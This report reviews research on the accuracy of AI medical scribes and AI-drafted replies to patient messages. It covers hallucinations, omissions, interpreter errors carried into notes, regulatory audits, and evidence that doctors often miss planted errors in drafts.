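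When transcripts differ greatly in quality, WER usually ranks them in the same order as measures of severity do. On one set of English recordings, Lu and colleagues found that WER fell from 14.5% for the smallest version of Whisper to 4.7% for the largest, while their severity score fell from 0.39 to 0.14. In the hospital notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, professional transcriptionists reduced the error rate from 7.4% to 0.4%, and far fewer notes then contained a clinically significant error. However, the share of errors that were clinically significant rose from 5.7% before the transcriptionists' corrections to 8.9% among the remaining errors.

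WER can also show that a recogniser is unsuitable for some speakers, even without a measure of how serious each error is. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, a condition that affects the muscles used for speech. The best services had a WER of 1% to 2% for speakers with mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51% for those with severe dysarthria. They also found that WER and BERTScore ranked utterances in almost the same way, with a correlation of −0.95. This does not show that WER measures harm, because BERTScore matched the doctors' labels little better than WER did in the study by Ellis and colleagues.

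Small differences in WER are much less informative. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added steady background noise to 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them with Whisper and had a language model write structured notes. The quietest noise raised WER only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of notes rated unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. With louder noise, WER rose to 18.0% while the unsafe share fell slightly to 25.7%, probably because the effect depends on which words the noise obscures. Another language model rated the notes using a list of facts that doctors had checked, so the unsafe shares are less certain than the WER figures.

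A low WER over a long conversation can also hide a serious error. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, the mean WER across six interviews was 9.4%. One patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a test of concentration, but the transcript contained only three of the five letters. Two missing letters hardly affect the WER of an interview with thousands of words, but they could make a correct answer look like a sign of impairment.

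## Medical notes written by AI scribes

Word error rate measures errors in a transcript, but a doctor who uses an AI scribe may never read the transcript, only the note that a language model writes from it and the doctor signs. According to *Beyond human ears*, about 30% of physician practices used AI scribes by 2025, and one large health system used them in over 2.5 million consultations in 14 months. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that 14% of 1,003 UK general practitioners surveyed in August 2025 already used an AI scribe, and that another 39% planned to start soon.

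### Errors at each stage

The speech recogniser can get people's words wrong. *For the record* describes a test on dictated orthodontic records in which one recogniser changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Conversation is harder to transcribe than dictation. Patients often answer a question with "mm-hm" or "uh-uh", and recognisers frequently transcribe these sounds wrongly or leave them out, so the notes can lose a patient's yes or no. Recognisers also make more errors with non-native speakers than with native speakers, and more with Black patients than with white patients. Some, such as Whisper, invent sentences during pauses.

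Even when the transcript is correct, the language model that writes the note can be wrong about what the words mean, who they are about and which of them matter. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a doctor at UConn Health, describes a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein, which the scribe took to mean that she was a vegetarian. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's own. Another included an instruction for the patient to have a blood test in one week, when the doctor had meant one week before the next appointment.

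An AI scribe that works from sound alone cannot recover information that nobody said aloud. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, measured this with 100 simulated interviews in which pharmacists asked about a patient's medicines while the packages were in view. The researchers gave Google's Gemini model either the full video or only the sound, and checked 2,160 details in its records. With video, it got 98% right and made 10 omissions. With sound alone, it got 81% right and made 358 omissions. Most of the loss was in the strength and form of each medicine, which people tend to read from the box without saying. The researchers had tuned their instructions to the video version, so better instructions might narrow the gap.

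### From the consultation to the next doctor

A patient in England read in an AI scribe's summary that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", meaning none (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). The case comes from *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), for which Healthwatch England, the country's official patient watchdog, collected patients' experiences.

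Neither account shows at which stage the word "null" was lost. If the doctor read the result aloud, the recogniser could have missed the word, or the language model could have dropped it while shortening the transcript. The draft then contained a real diagnosis in an ordinary sentence, and the clinician did not notice the mistake. The patient noticed it because they worked in healthcare. Staff eventually corrected the summary and called the error a typo.

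Suppose the patient had not noticed. A year later, a doctor who was not at the first consultation sees them about tingling in one hand and finds demyelination in their record. The recording may no longer exist, because NHS England guidance recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. The original test result would show whether the record is correct, but the doctor has little reason to look for it, since tingling fits the diagnosis. If the doctor then mentions demyelination in a referral letter, the specialist will have two documents that agree, both based on the same missing word.

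Omissions are even harder for the next doctor to notice, because the note still looks complete. In another of the English cases, a summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient should seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

Errors by older dictation software can lead to the wrong treatment. *Beyond human ears* describes a case in which a speech recogniser wrote "no vascular flow" instead of "normal vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In another case, an error about a tumour's location led to surgery on the wrong site.

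### When the interpreter makes the mistake

Sometimes a person makes the error before the software does anything. When a doctor and patient need an interpreter, the scribe picks up most statements twice, in two languages, and the versions may differ. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested how often interpreters' mistakes ended up in the note.

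The researchers wrote five consultations in Spanish and English and planted 20 interpreter errors in them, ten that changed what the patient or a child's carer had said and ten that changed what the clinician had said. Three medical students who were native Spanish speakers acted out the scripts. In August 2025, the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Product A explicitly supported Spanish, and product B used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two reviewers then looked for each error in each note and agreed in 39 of 40 cases.

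| Interpreter errors | Carried into product A's notes | Carried into product B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Omissions | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitutions | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Additions | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| In patients' speech | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In clinicians' speech | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The two products differ by one error, so the study gives no reason to prefer either. The difference between patients and clinicians is much larger. A scribe that relied mainly on the English speech would produce this pattern, because it would use the clinician's own words but only the interpreter's version of the patient's. That cannot be the whole explanation, because product A twice recovered details that the patient's side had given in Spanish and the interpreter had left out: a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash. Every patient spoke Spanish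 and every clinician spoke English, so the study cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of the speaker's role.

The low figures for clinicians' speech also don't count mistakes that reached the patient but not the note. In one script, the clinician said to take two Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes said six, so Rabotin and colleagues counted the error as not carried over. A doctor who later read either note would assume that the patient had received the right instruction.

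Some results were hard to classify. One patient said they did not hear well and sometimes had ringing in the right ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and product A's note included "no other hearing problems", which nobody had said. In another script, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded a no for both symptoms.

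Rabotin and colleagues counted these three false denials as carried-over errors because each followed from something the interpreter had left out, but they could also be called hallucinations. Excluding them from the carried-over errors lowers the overall rates to 45% (9 of 20) for product A and 55% (11 of 20) for product B. For patients' speech, product A's rate falls to 7 of 10 and product B's stays at 10 of 10. For clinicians' speech, the rates are 2 of 10 and 1 of 10. Under either label, the next doctor will read that the patient has no black stools and may not ask again.

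The researchers examined only the finished notes, so they could not tell which stage had failed. When a Spanish detail was missing, the recogniser might have failed to transcribe it, or the transcript might have included it but the language model used the interpreter's English version instead. A better Spanish recogniser would help only in the first case.

The study also did not compare the scribes with a human note-taker. A doctor who knows no Spanish can write down only what the interpreter says, and would probably have repeated all ten errors made in interpreting the patients' speech. The scribes' notes may therefore be no worse than the notes they replace, at least for such doctors.

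### Error rates in ordinary notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted errors in AI-written medical notes sentence by sentence. The researchers work at Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe. They had a language model write notes from the transcripts of 25 mock consultations, using 18 different sets of instructions and workflows, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

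The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47%. They classed 84 of these as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also omitted relevant information from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%, and 286 of these omissions were major.

The average note had about 29 sentences, with 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. The omission rate looks small partly because a transcript contains many sentences, such as greetings, that no doctor would want in a note. The totals also combine good and bad versions of the software, so the overall rate does not describe any single product. One version listed the facts in the transcript before writing and produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while another, with more detailed style instructions, produced one.

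In a study by Taylor and colleagues, 31 doctors at UC Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts (4.7%), each judging drafts from their own consultations.

- 64 drafts (18%) left out something the doctor would have included.
- 41 drafts (11.5%) contained a hallucination.
- 33 drafts (9.3%) contained something from the conversation that did not belong there or that the scribe had attributed to the wrong person.
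- 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that the doctor considered a serious risk if nobody corrected it.

One serious error was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. If serious errors were as common in all 7,545 drafts as in the rated ones, about 400 drafts would have contained them. This estimate is rough because the doctors were volunteers and most rated fewer drafts than the organisers requested.

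According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), researchers from the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians to compare their notes. Thirty raters scored the notes out of 50 without knowing who or what had written them. The scale had ten parts, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

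The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 and the scribes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. The gaps were wider in recordings with background noise or a masked speaker. The researchers' contracts barred them from publishing results for individual products, so the averages may hide large differences between scribes.

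### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

| Study | Material | Who judged | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcripts of mock consultations | Two doctors with the transcript | Share of sentences with an error |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real consultations | The doctor who had been there | Share of notes with an error |
| Veterans Health Administration | Recordings of simulated visits | Raters who did not know the author | Average quality out of 50 |

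At first sight, a hallucination rate of 1.47% is far better than one of 11.5%. But the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of notes. If each sentence in a 29-sentence note had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

That is three times the rate at UC Davis. The true share of notes containing hallucinations is likely to be lower than 35%, because hallucinations probably cluster in particular notes. Even so, the notes behind the better-looking figure may be the less accurate ones.

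It may also come from stricter checking. The doctors in the first study went through the transcript line by line, while the doctors at UC Davis relied on their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, and could have missed errors. The UC Davis doctors also judged the output of the whole system, including any errors in speech recognition, whereas Asgari and colleagues started from existing transcripts and tested only the language model. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for research on medical summaries, cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Because the studies' methods differ so much, this range is little help in judging which software is safest.

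Quality scores have a different weakness, in that points for good organisation can offset a factual error. In a small outpatient trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), 18 AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' own notes for the same appointments averaged 34.6. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, but slightly less accurate.

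This result appears to conflict with the Veterans Health Administration study, possibly because the clinicians wrote their notes under different conditions. The outpatient clinicians wrote theirs during normal work. Those in the Veterans study worked from recordings, outside a real clinic, and may have had more time to write a good note. AI scribes could plausibly write worse notes than careful clinicians but match those of hurried ones.

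All these studies examined drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on the notes that go into the record after a clinician has edited them.

### Who corrected the older dictated notes

Evidence about review often comes from dictation, where a doctor speaks the note itself instead of recording a conversation. Zhou and colleagues studied dictated hospital notes from 2016 and found that 63.6% had at least one clinically significant error before any correction, compared with 7.8% after the doctors had signed them. *For the record* cites this fall after "human review" to support checking AI drafts.

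Professional transcriptionists accounted for 88% of the fall in the number of faulty notes, and for an even larger share of the fall in individual errors. The notes contained 468 clinically significant errors at the start, 41 after the transcriptionists' work and 21 after the doctors' review.

A transcriptionist's job is to compare the text with the recording, but with most AI scribes nobody does this. The doctor gets the draft directly and has to find every error alone, usually from memory. Some services have a human scribe check the draft first, but a clinic without such a service cannot infer from the fall to 7.8% how well its own doctors will do.

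Dictation software that sends text straight to the doctor is a closer comparison to AI scribes. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study of emergency departments in which documents made this way had 4.3 times as many errors as typed ones and took 18% longer. Speech recognition has improved since then, so these figures probably overstate the problems with current software.

Even two stages of review let some plain errors through. One signed note described a "grown mass" where the doctor had said "groin mass".

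### What patients in England reported

Healthwatch England began its research after patients complained that AI scribes were putting errors in their records. It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and collected 44 accounts from people who chose to share their experiences. In several of these accounts, the patient noticed an error that the health professional had missed. Stanciuc describes two more of Healthwatch England's cases. In one, the scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. In the other, it wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

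The accounts are not enough to estimate an error rate, because people with a complaint are more likely to share their experiences and patients cannot report errors they have not seen. One person wrote that a letter from the clinic was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

The poll gives better evidence about trust. It found 38% in favour of introducing scribes across the health service and 37% against, but strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 21% to 11%. Most people (69%) said they would feel more comfortable if the health professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's work.

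Many patients may not know that they have AI-written notes to check. Of the 2,795 respondents who had seen a health professional in the previous year, nearly 90% were not aware of an AI scribe being used. Some of them will have had appointments without one, but others may not have been told. One patient who found out afterwards wrote that they felt "violated" and would have shared less with the doctor.

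Distrust can also make the record incomplete, even when the software makes no mistakes. While 48% of respondents were comfortable with a scribe in a routine health check, only 28% were in a conversation about mental health and 23% in one about domestic abuse. If a patient does not mention abuse because a scribe is in use, the abuse will be missing from both the recording and the note, so comparing the two will not reveal the gap.

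### What Ontario's auditor found

The Ontario government approved 20 companies from which doctors could buy AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the government chose them. During the selection, evaluators had found incorrect, hallucinated or missing information in notes from most of the approved companies' products. Eleven of the approved companies had submitted no outside audit reports or security certification, and five had not provided the required assessments of security threats and privacy. The auditor concluded that the agencies responsible had not evaluated the systems adequately.

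The test used two simulated consultations, and all 20 products had some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Nine invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* adds that scribes recorded prescriptions incorrectly and missed important details about mental health.

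Two consultations can reveal a problem, but they are too few to estimate how often it occurs. Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the evaluation took place several years ago and that newer systems are better. This is a good reason not to apply the results to current scribes, but it does not address the auditor's criticism of the selection process, in which products were approved despite errors that its own evaluators had found in their notes.

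### Review and the time it takes

The usual reply to such findings is that a doctor must review every note. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research organisation, considers the inaccuracies in Ontario a manageable risk if buyers choose products carefully and people review the notes. It also describes a safeguard in which clinicians confirm they have reviewed an AI-generated note before it enters the record.

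A requirement to review does not guarantee a careful review. Fortune (2025) reported on a patient in the UK whose record contained factual errors from an AI tool. The rules for that kind of tool required a clinician to check its output first, but the practice appears to have let the errors through. At UC Davis, doctors left 143 of 960 drafts, or 14.9%, completely unedited. This alone does not prove carelessness, because the doctors in the pilot found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words that a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which suggests that they had very different ideas of what review involved. (The reasons why reviewers miss errors are clearer from research on AI-drafted replies to patients.)

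Checking the notes also takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use a scribe. Of the 141 general practitioners in the UK survey who used a scribe, 80% said they spent less time on documentation, although 32% said errors occurred often or always. Measured savings vary. *Beyond human ears* cites a study in which 45 clinicians saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment and after-hours work on records fell by 29.3%. Another study found a saving of only 34 seconds per note. In a randomised trial of two scribes described in *For the record*, only one did better than usual care.

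*For the record* also found that time savings were more consistent in studies whose authors declared financial ties to the product. Some of the strongest evidence of benefit concerns burnout. In the largest survey the paper reviewed, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after they started using a scribe. Most of the burnout studies had no control group, so other changes could explain part of the improvement.

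In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That is longer than the 2.6 minutes saved per appointment, but the figures are compatible because clinicians without a scribe also spend time writing. The studies do not show how much of the saving would remain if every doctor checked every draft thoroughly. Andrews warns that because scribes are supposed to save time, clinics may expect doctors to see more patients, leaving less time for review.

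Some products try to make checking faster. Amazon's HealthScribe links statements in the note to the relevant parts of the transcript, so a doctor can check where a sentence came from. This should help with statements the language model invented. It is less useful for omissions, because there is no sentence to click on. It is also less useful for speech recognition errors. If the recogniser dropped the word "null", it will be missing from both the transcript and the note.

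## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Patients in many health systems can write to their doctors through an online portal. Primary care physicians receive almost 50 of these messages a day, Biro and Ratwani report in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. More than 100 health systems now use generative AI to help answer them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A language model drafts a reply based on the patient's message and often parts of the medical record. The doctor then edits the draft or writes a reply from scratch.

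AI-drafted replies should be easier for doctors to check than an AI scribe's notes, because doctors can read the patient's message next to the draft. When they review a scribe's note, they often have only their memory to compare it with.

### A test with four planted errors

In 2025, Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues published a test of how often doctors catch errors in such drafts. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area and gave them 18 patient messages with AI-written replies to review and edit. Four of the replies contained errors:

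- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- One mistook a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested 20 doctors on AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to correct each error. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. The study measured the miss rate unusually directly, because the researchers knew in advance which drafts were wrong.

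Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine) sent each faulty reply without any edits, so at least four others changed something but left the error in. A clinic that monitored its doctors' reviews by counting edits would wrongly classify those doctors as careful.

After the exercise, 90% of the 20 doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. But 19 of the doctors had sent at least one reply containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe.

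The sample was small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 43% to 82%. Four errors are too few to represent all the mistakes a language model can make. The doctors knew that no real patient would read their replies, which may have made them less careful than usual, or more careful if they suspected a test. No doctors answered the same messages without drafts, so the study does not show how many would have missed the two emergencies anyway.

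### The child with ketoacidosis

One message in the test described textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, which occurs when the body has too little insulin to use sugar and breaks down fat instead, making the blood acidic. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, much like a stomach virus, but it can kill a child who doesn't get hospital treatment in time. The AI draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and Medical Economics reports that only five of the 20 doctors flagged the problem.

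Generic advice about a stomach virus can be accurate in every sentence, so a doctor who checks an AI draft line by line may find nothing to correct. To notice that the advice doesn't fit a child's symptoms, the doctor has to read the symptoms and think about what could cause them, which is most of the work of answering the message without a draft.

### Why doctors miss errors

Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations from earlier research on how people work with machines. Doctors may rely too much on automated advice, pay less attention when a system is usually right, or find it hard to think of another diagnosis once they have read a plausible one. Their study was not designed to separate these causes, so most of the evidence for them comes from other experiments.

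Automation bias has the best support. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases had faulty advice, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

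Both groups had AI advice, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped rather than because bad advice did harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* helps to separate the two effects. In its simulation with 223 health professionals, incorrect AI advice made participants less accurate than they were at baseline.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

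Doctors may also miss errors because errors are rare. Most of the drafts in the messaging study were sound, and Biro and colleagues wrote that this "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", meaning that the doctors' attention may have slipped. This is conjecture, because the researchers did not vary the share of faulty drafts. If it is correct, doctors could miss an even larger share of errors in a clinic where only one draft in a hundred is dangerous.

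The evidence that time pressure makes doctors miss errors is also mostly indirect. Primary care physicians spend more than half their day on messages and documentation, so they have good reason to hurry. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, measured how long doctors at a Dutch hospital took to start replying after opening a message. The median was 34 seconds for those who started with a blank page and 53 seconds for those who kept a substantial part of the draft. The extra 19 seconds is enough to read a typical draft of about 50 words, but not to look much up. This suggests that doctors review drafts quickly, but it doesn't establish that slower reviews would catch more errors.

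Fluent writing could make a wrong draft more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it reviewed did not test directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which used a language model to look for errors in drafts, provides some indirect evidence. The drafts that clinicians chose to use had fewer errors than the others (0.27 per draft compared with 0.69), but a larger share of the errors in them were subtle mistakes in clinical reasoning, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care. Clinicians seem to reject drafts with obvious errors more readily than drafts with subtle ones, though they may have corrected some of the subtle errors before sending the replies.

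Biro and Ratwani's test does not clearly support their claim that missing content can be harder to spot than incorrect content. Doctors missed the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccine advice about as often as the two emergencies. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) also note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro's team caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. One would still expect omissions to be especially hard to catch, since they leave nothing on the page to notice, and with so few errors of each kind, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

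### When the draft supplies the judgement

An earlier study raised the broader concern that a draft may change what the doctor decides as well as how the doctor words the reply. For *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) worked with six radiation oncologists in Boston in 2023. The researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, to create 100 simulated questions from cancer patients and draft the replies. The oncologists first answered questions in their own words, and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they were acceptable to send.

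The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two other doctors helped sort the content of each reply into ten categories, such as education about a condition or an instruction to come in for an examination. The edited drafts were much closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the oncologists' own replies. GPT-4's drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' replies, but less often included an instruction to come in, urgently or otherwise.

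Agreement between the doctors also increased. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.10 for the content of replies they wrote themselves and 0.52 for the drafts they edited. If the doctors had used the drafts only to word their own views, the content of their replies should have differed about as much as before. Chen and colleagues concluded that the doctors may have adopted GPT-4's assessment instead of using the drafts to express their own.

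But the doctors may have left in material they considered harmless. A doctor who would never take the time to write a paragraph about managing nausea has little reason to delete a good one. This would make the edited replies similar to the drafts and to each other, even if the doctor's view of the patient had not changed. This explanation is less reassuring when the draft omits an instruction to come in, because the doctor then has to add it.

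In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one, a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was, as happened with the child with ketoacidosis. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without edits.

These figures are for a model from 2023. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing their source. On a five-point scale, drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95, while those from two newer systems, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. Better drafts should contain fewer errors, but they may also give doctors less reason to form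 their own view.

### An invented procedure that most doctors caught

Physicians' review of AI drafts worked better in a test of emergency department discharge notes in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six physicians wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

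A miss rate of one in six is much better than two in three, but it comes from six reviewers and a single error, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The physicians also had the advantage of having written their own notes on the same cases at least an hour before they saw the drafts. An invented splint is also a specific claim that a doctor can check against the record, unlike a diagnosis the draft omits.

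For five of the six physicians, the edited notes were closer in wording to the AI draft than to the notes they wrote by hand. A physician can therefore stay close to a draft and still catch an error in it. Staying close may even be better when the draft is good. Independent raters scored the unedited drafts at 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited notes at 4.38 and the handwritten ones at 4.20, so the physicians' edits slightly lowered the average.

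### Drafts that doctors do not use

A faulty draft does no direct harm if the doctor ignores it, and many doctors do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They started from the AI draft in 19.4% of cases.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three other early trials with similar initial rates, from 12% to 20%. In one of them, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with few or no edits, far below the 35% to 45% in the test by Biro and colleagues, although those researchers had asked the doctors to work from the drafts. The Dutch doctors started from the draft in 58% of their replies, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of its text.

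Low use of the drafts means fewer errors reach patients, but it doesn't show that doctors are good at finding them. The New York clinicians preferred short and informative drafts, so they may have rejected many for being too long. The software also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* suggests that the effort of reading so many irrelevant drafts discouraged clinicians from using them. A doctor who reads a draft and then writes a new reply may still have been influenced by the draft's diagnosis, and usage figures would not show this.

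### Editing time

Drafts are supposed to save time, but the measured savings vary widely.

| Study | Median time without a draft | Median time with a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in New York (NYU Tandon) | 355 seconds | 331 seconds |
| Replies at a Dutch hospital (Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues) | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Simulated discharge notes in Seoul (Song and colleagues) | 69.5 seconds | 32 seconds |

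The Dutch figure for replies written with a draft includes only those that kept at least a tenth of the draft, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In New York, the time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts offset the time saved in many cases. The Seoul physicians saved the most time, but they already knew the cases from writing them up by hand.

In 2026, researchers at Dartmouth approached the question by estimating how much a doctor would have to change. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. Their software counts which parts of the draft match the clinician's reply, which parts the clinician would delete, and what the clinician would have to add. It combines two shares into a single score:

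precision = matching content / all content in the draft

recall = matching content / all content in the clinician's reply

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If adding and deleting take equal effort, the score estimates how much editing the draft would save. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, a saving of about a quarter. This result comes from a set of 100 partly synthetic messages, as the team used most of the 146,000 conversations it collected for training.

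Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that physicians may take longer to edit a draft than to write a reply themselves. The study does not establish this, because the researchers estimated the edits and left measuring time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only once doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content.

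A low score does not always mean that a draft is bad. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was only 0.24, so the best AI drafts differed from a clinician's reply about as much as another clinician's reply did. The method also assumes that doctors edit a draft until it matches what they would have written themselves, which the oncologists in Boston did not do. Accepting a reply that differs from their own can save doctors more time, but it may also lead them to accept the AI's judgement.

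Models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, a gap that could lead to missed emergencies. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. For example, a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

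### Aids to review

General training has not solved the problem. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, but faulty advice still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people stop and consider other diagnoses, did not reduce medical students' errors. AI explanations do not reliably help either, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they can increase trust in wrong advice.

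Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical details such as medicine names, so that doctors know what to verify. This might have helped with the misspelled medicine in their test, but it would not have helped with ketoacidosis, which the draft did not mention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial of a different aid, which tells doctors how accurate the AI generally is and uses colours to show its confidence in each case.

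In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the AI what to change in its draft took less effort than editing the draft directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

Software can also check the draft before the doctor does. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study in which clinicians without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* points out that a second check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the doctor. Language models have particular trouble with omissions.

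Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of automated checker on pairs of medical notes, one with a planted error and one without. When the error was an added or altered statement, the checkers gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still missed most of the notes with omissions, flagging 36.9% of them and 6.2% of the complete notes.

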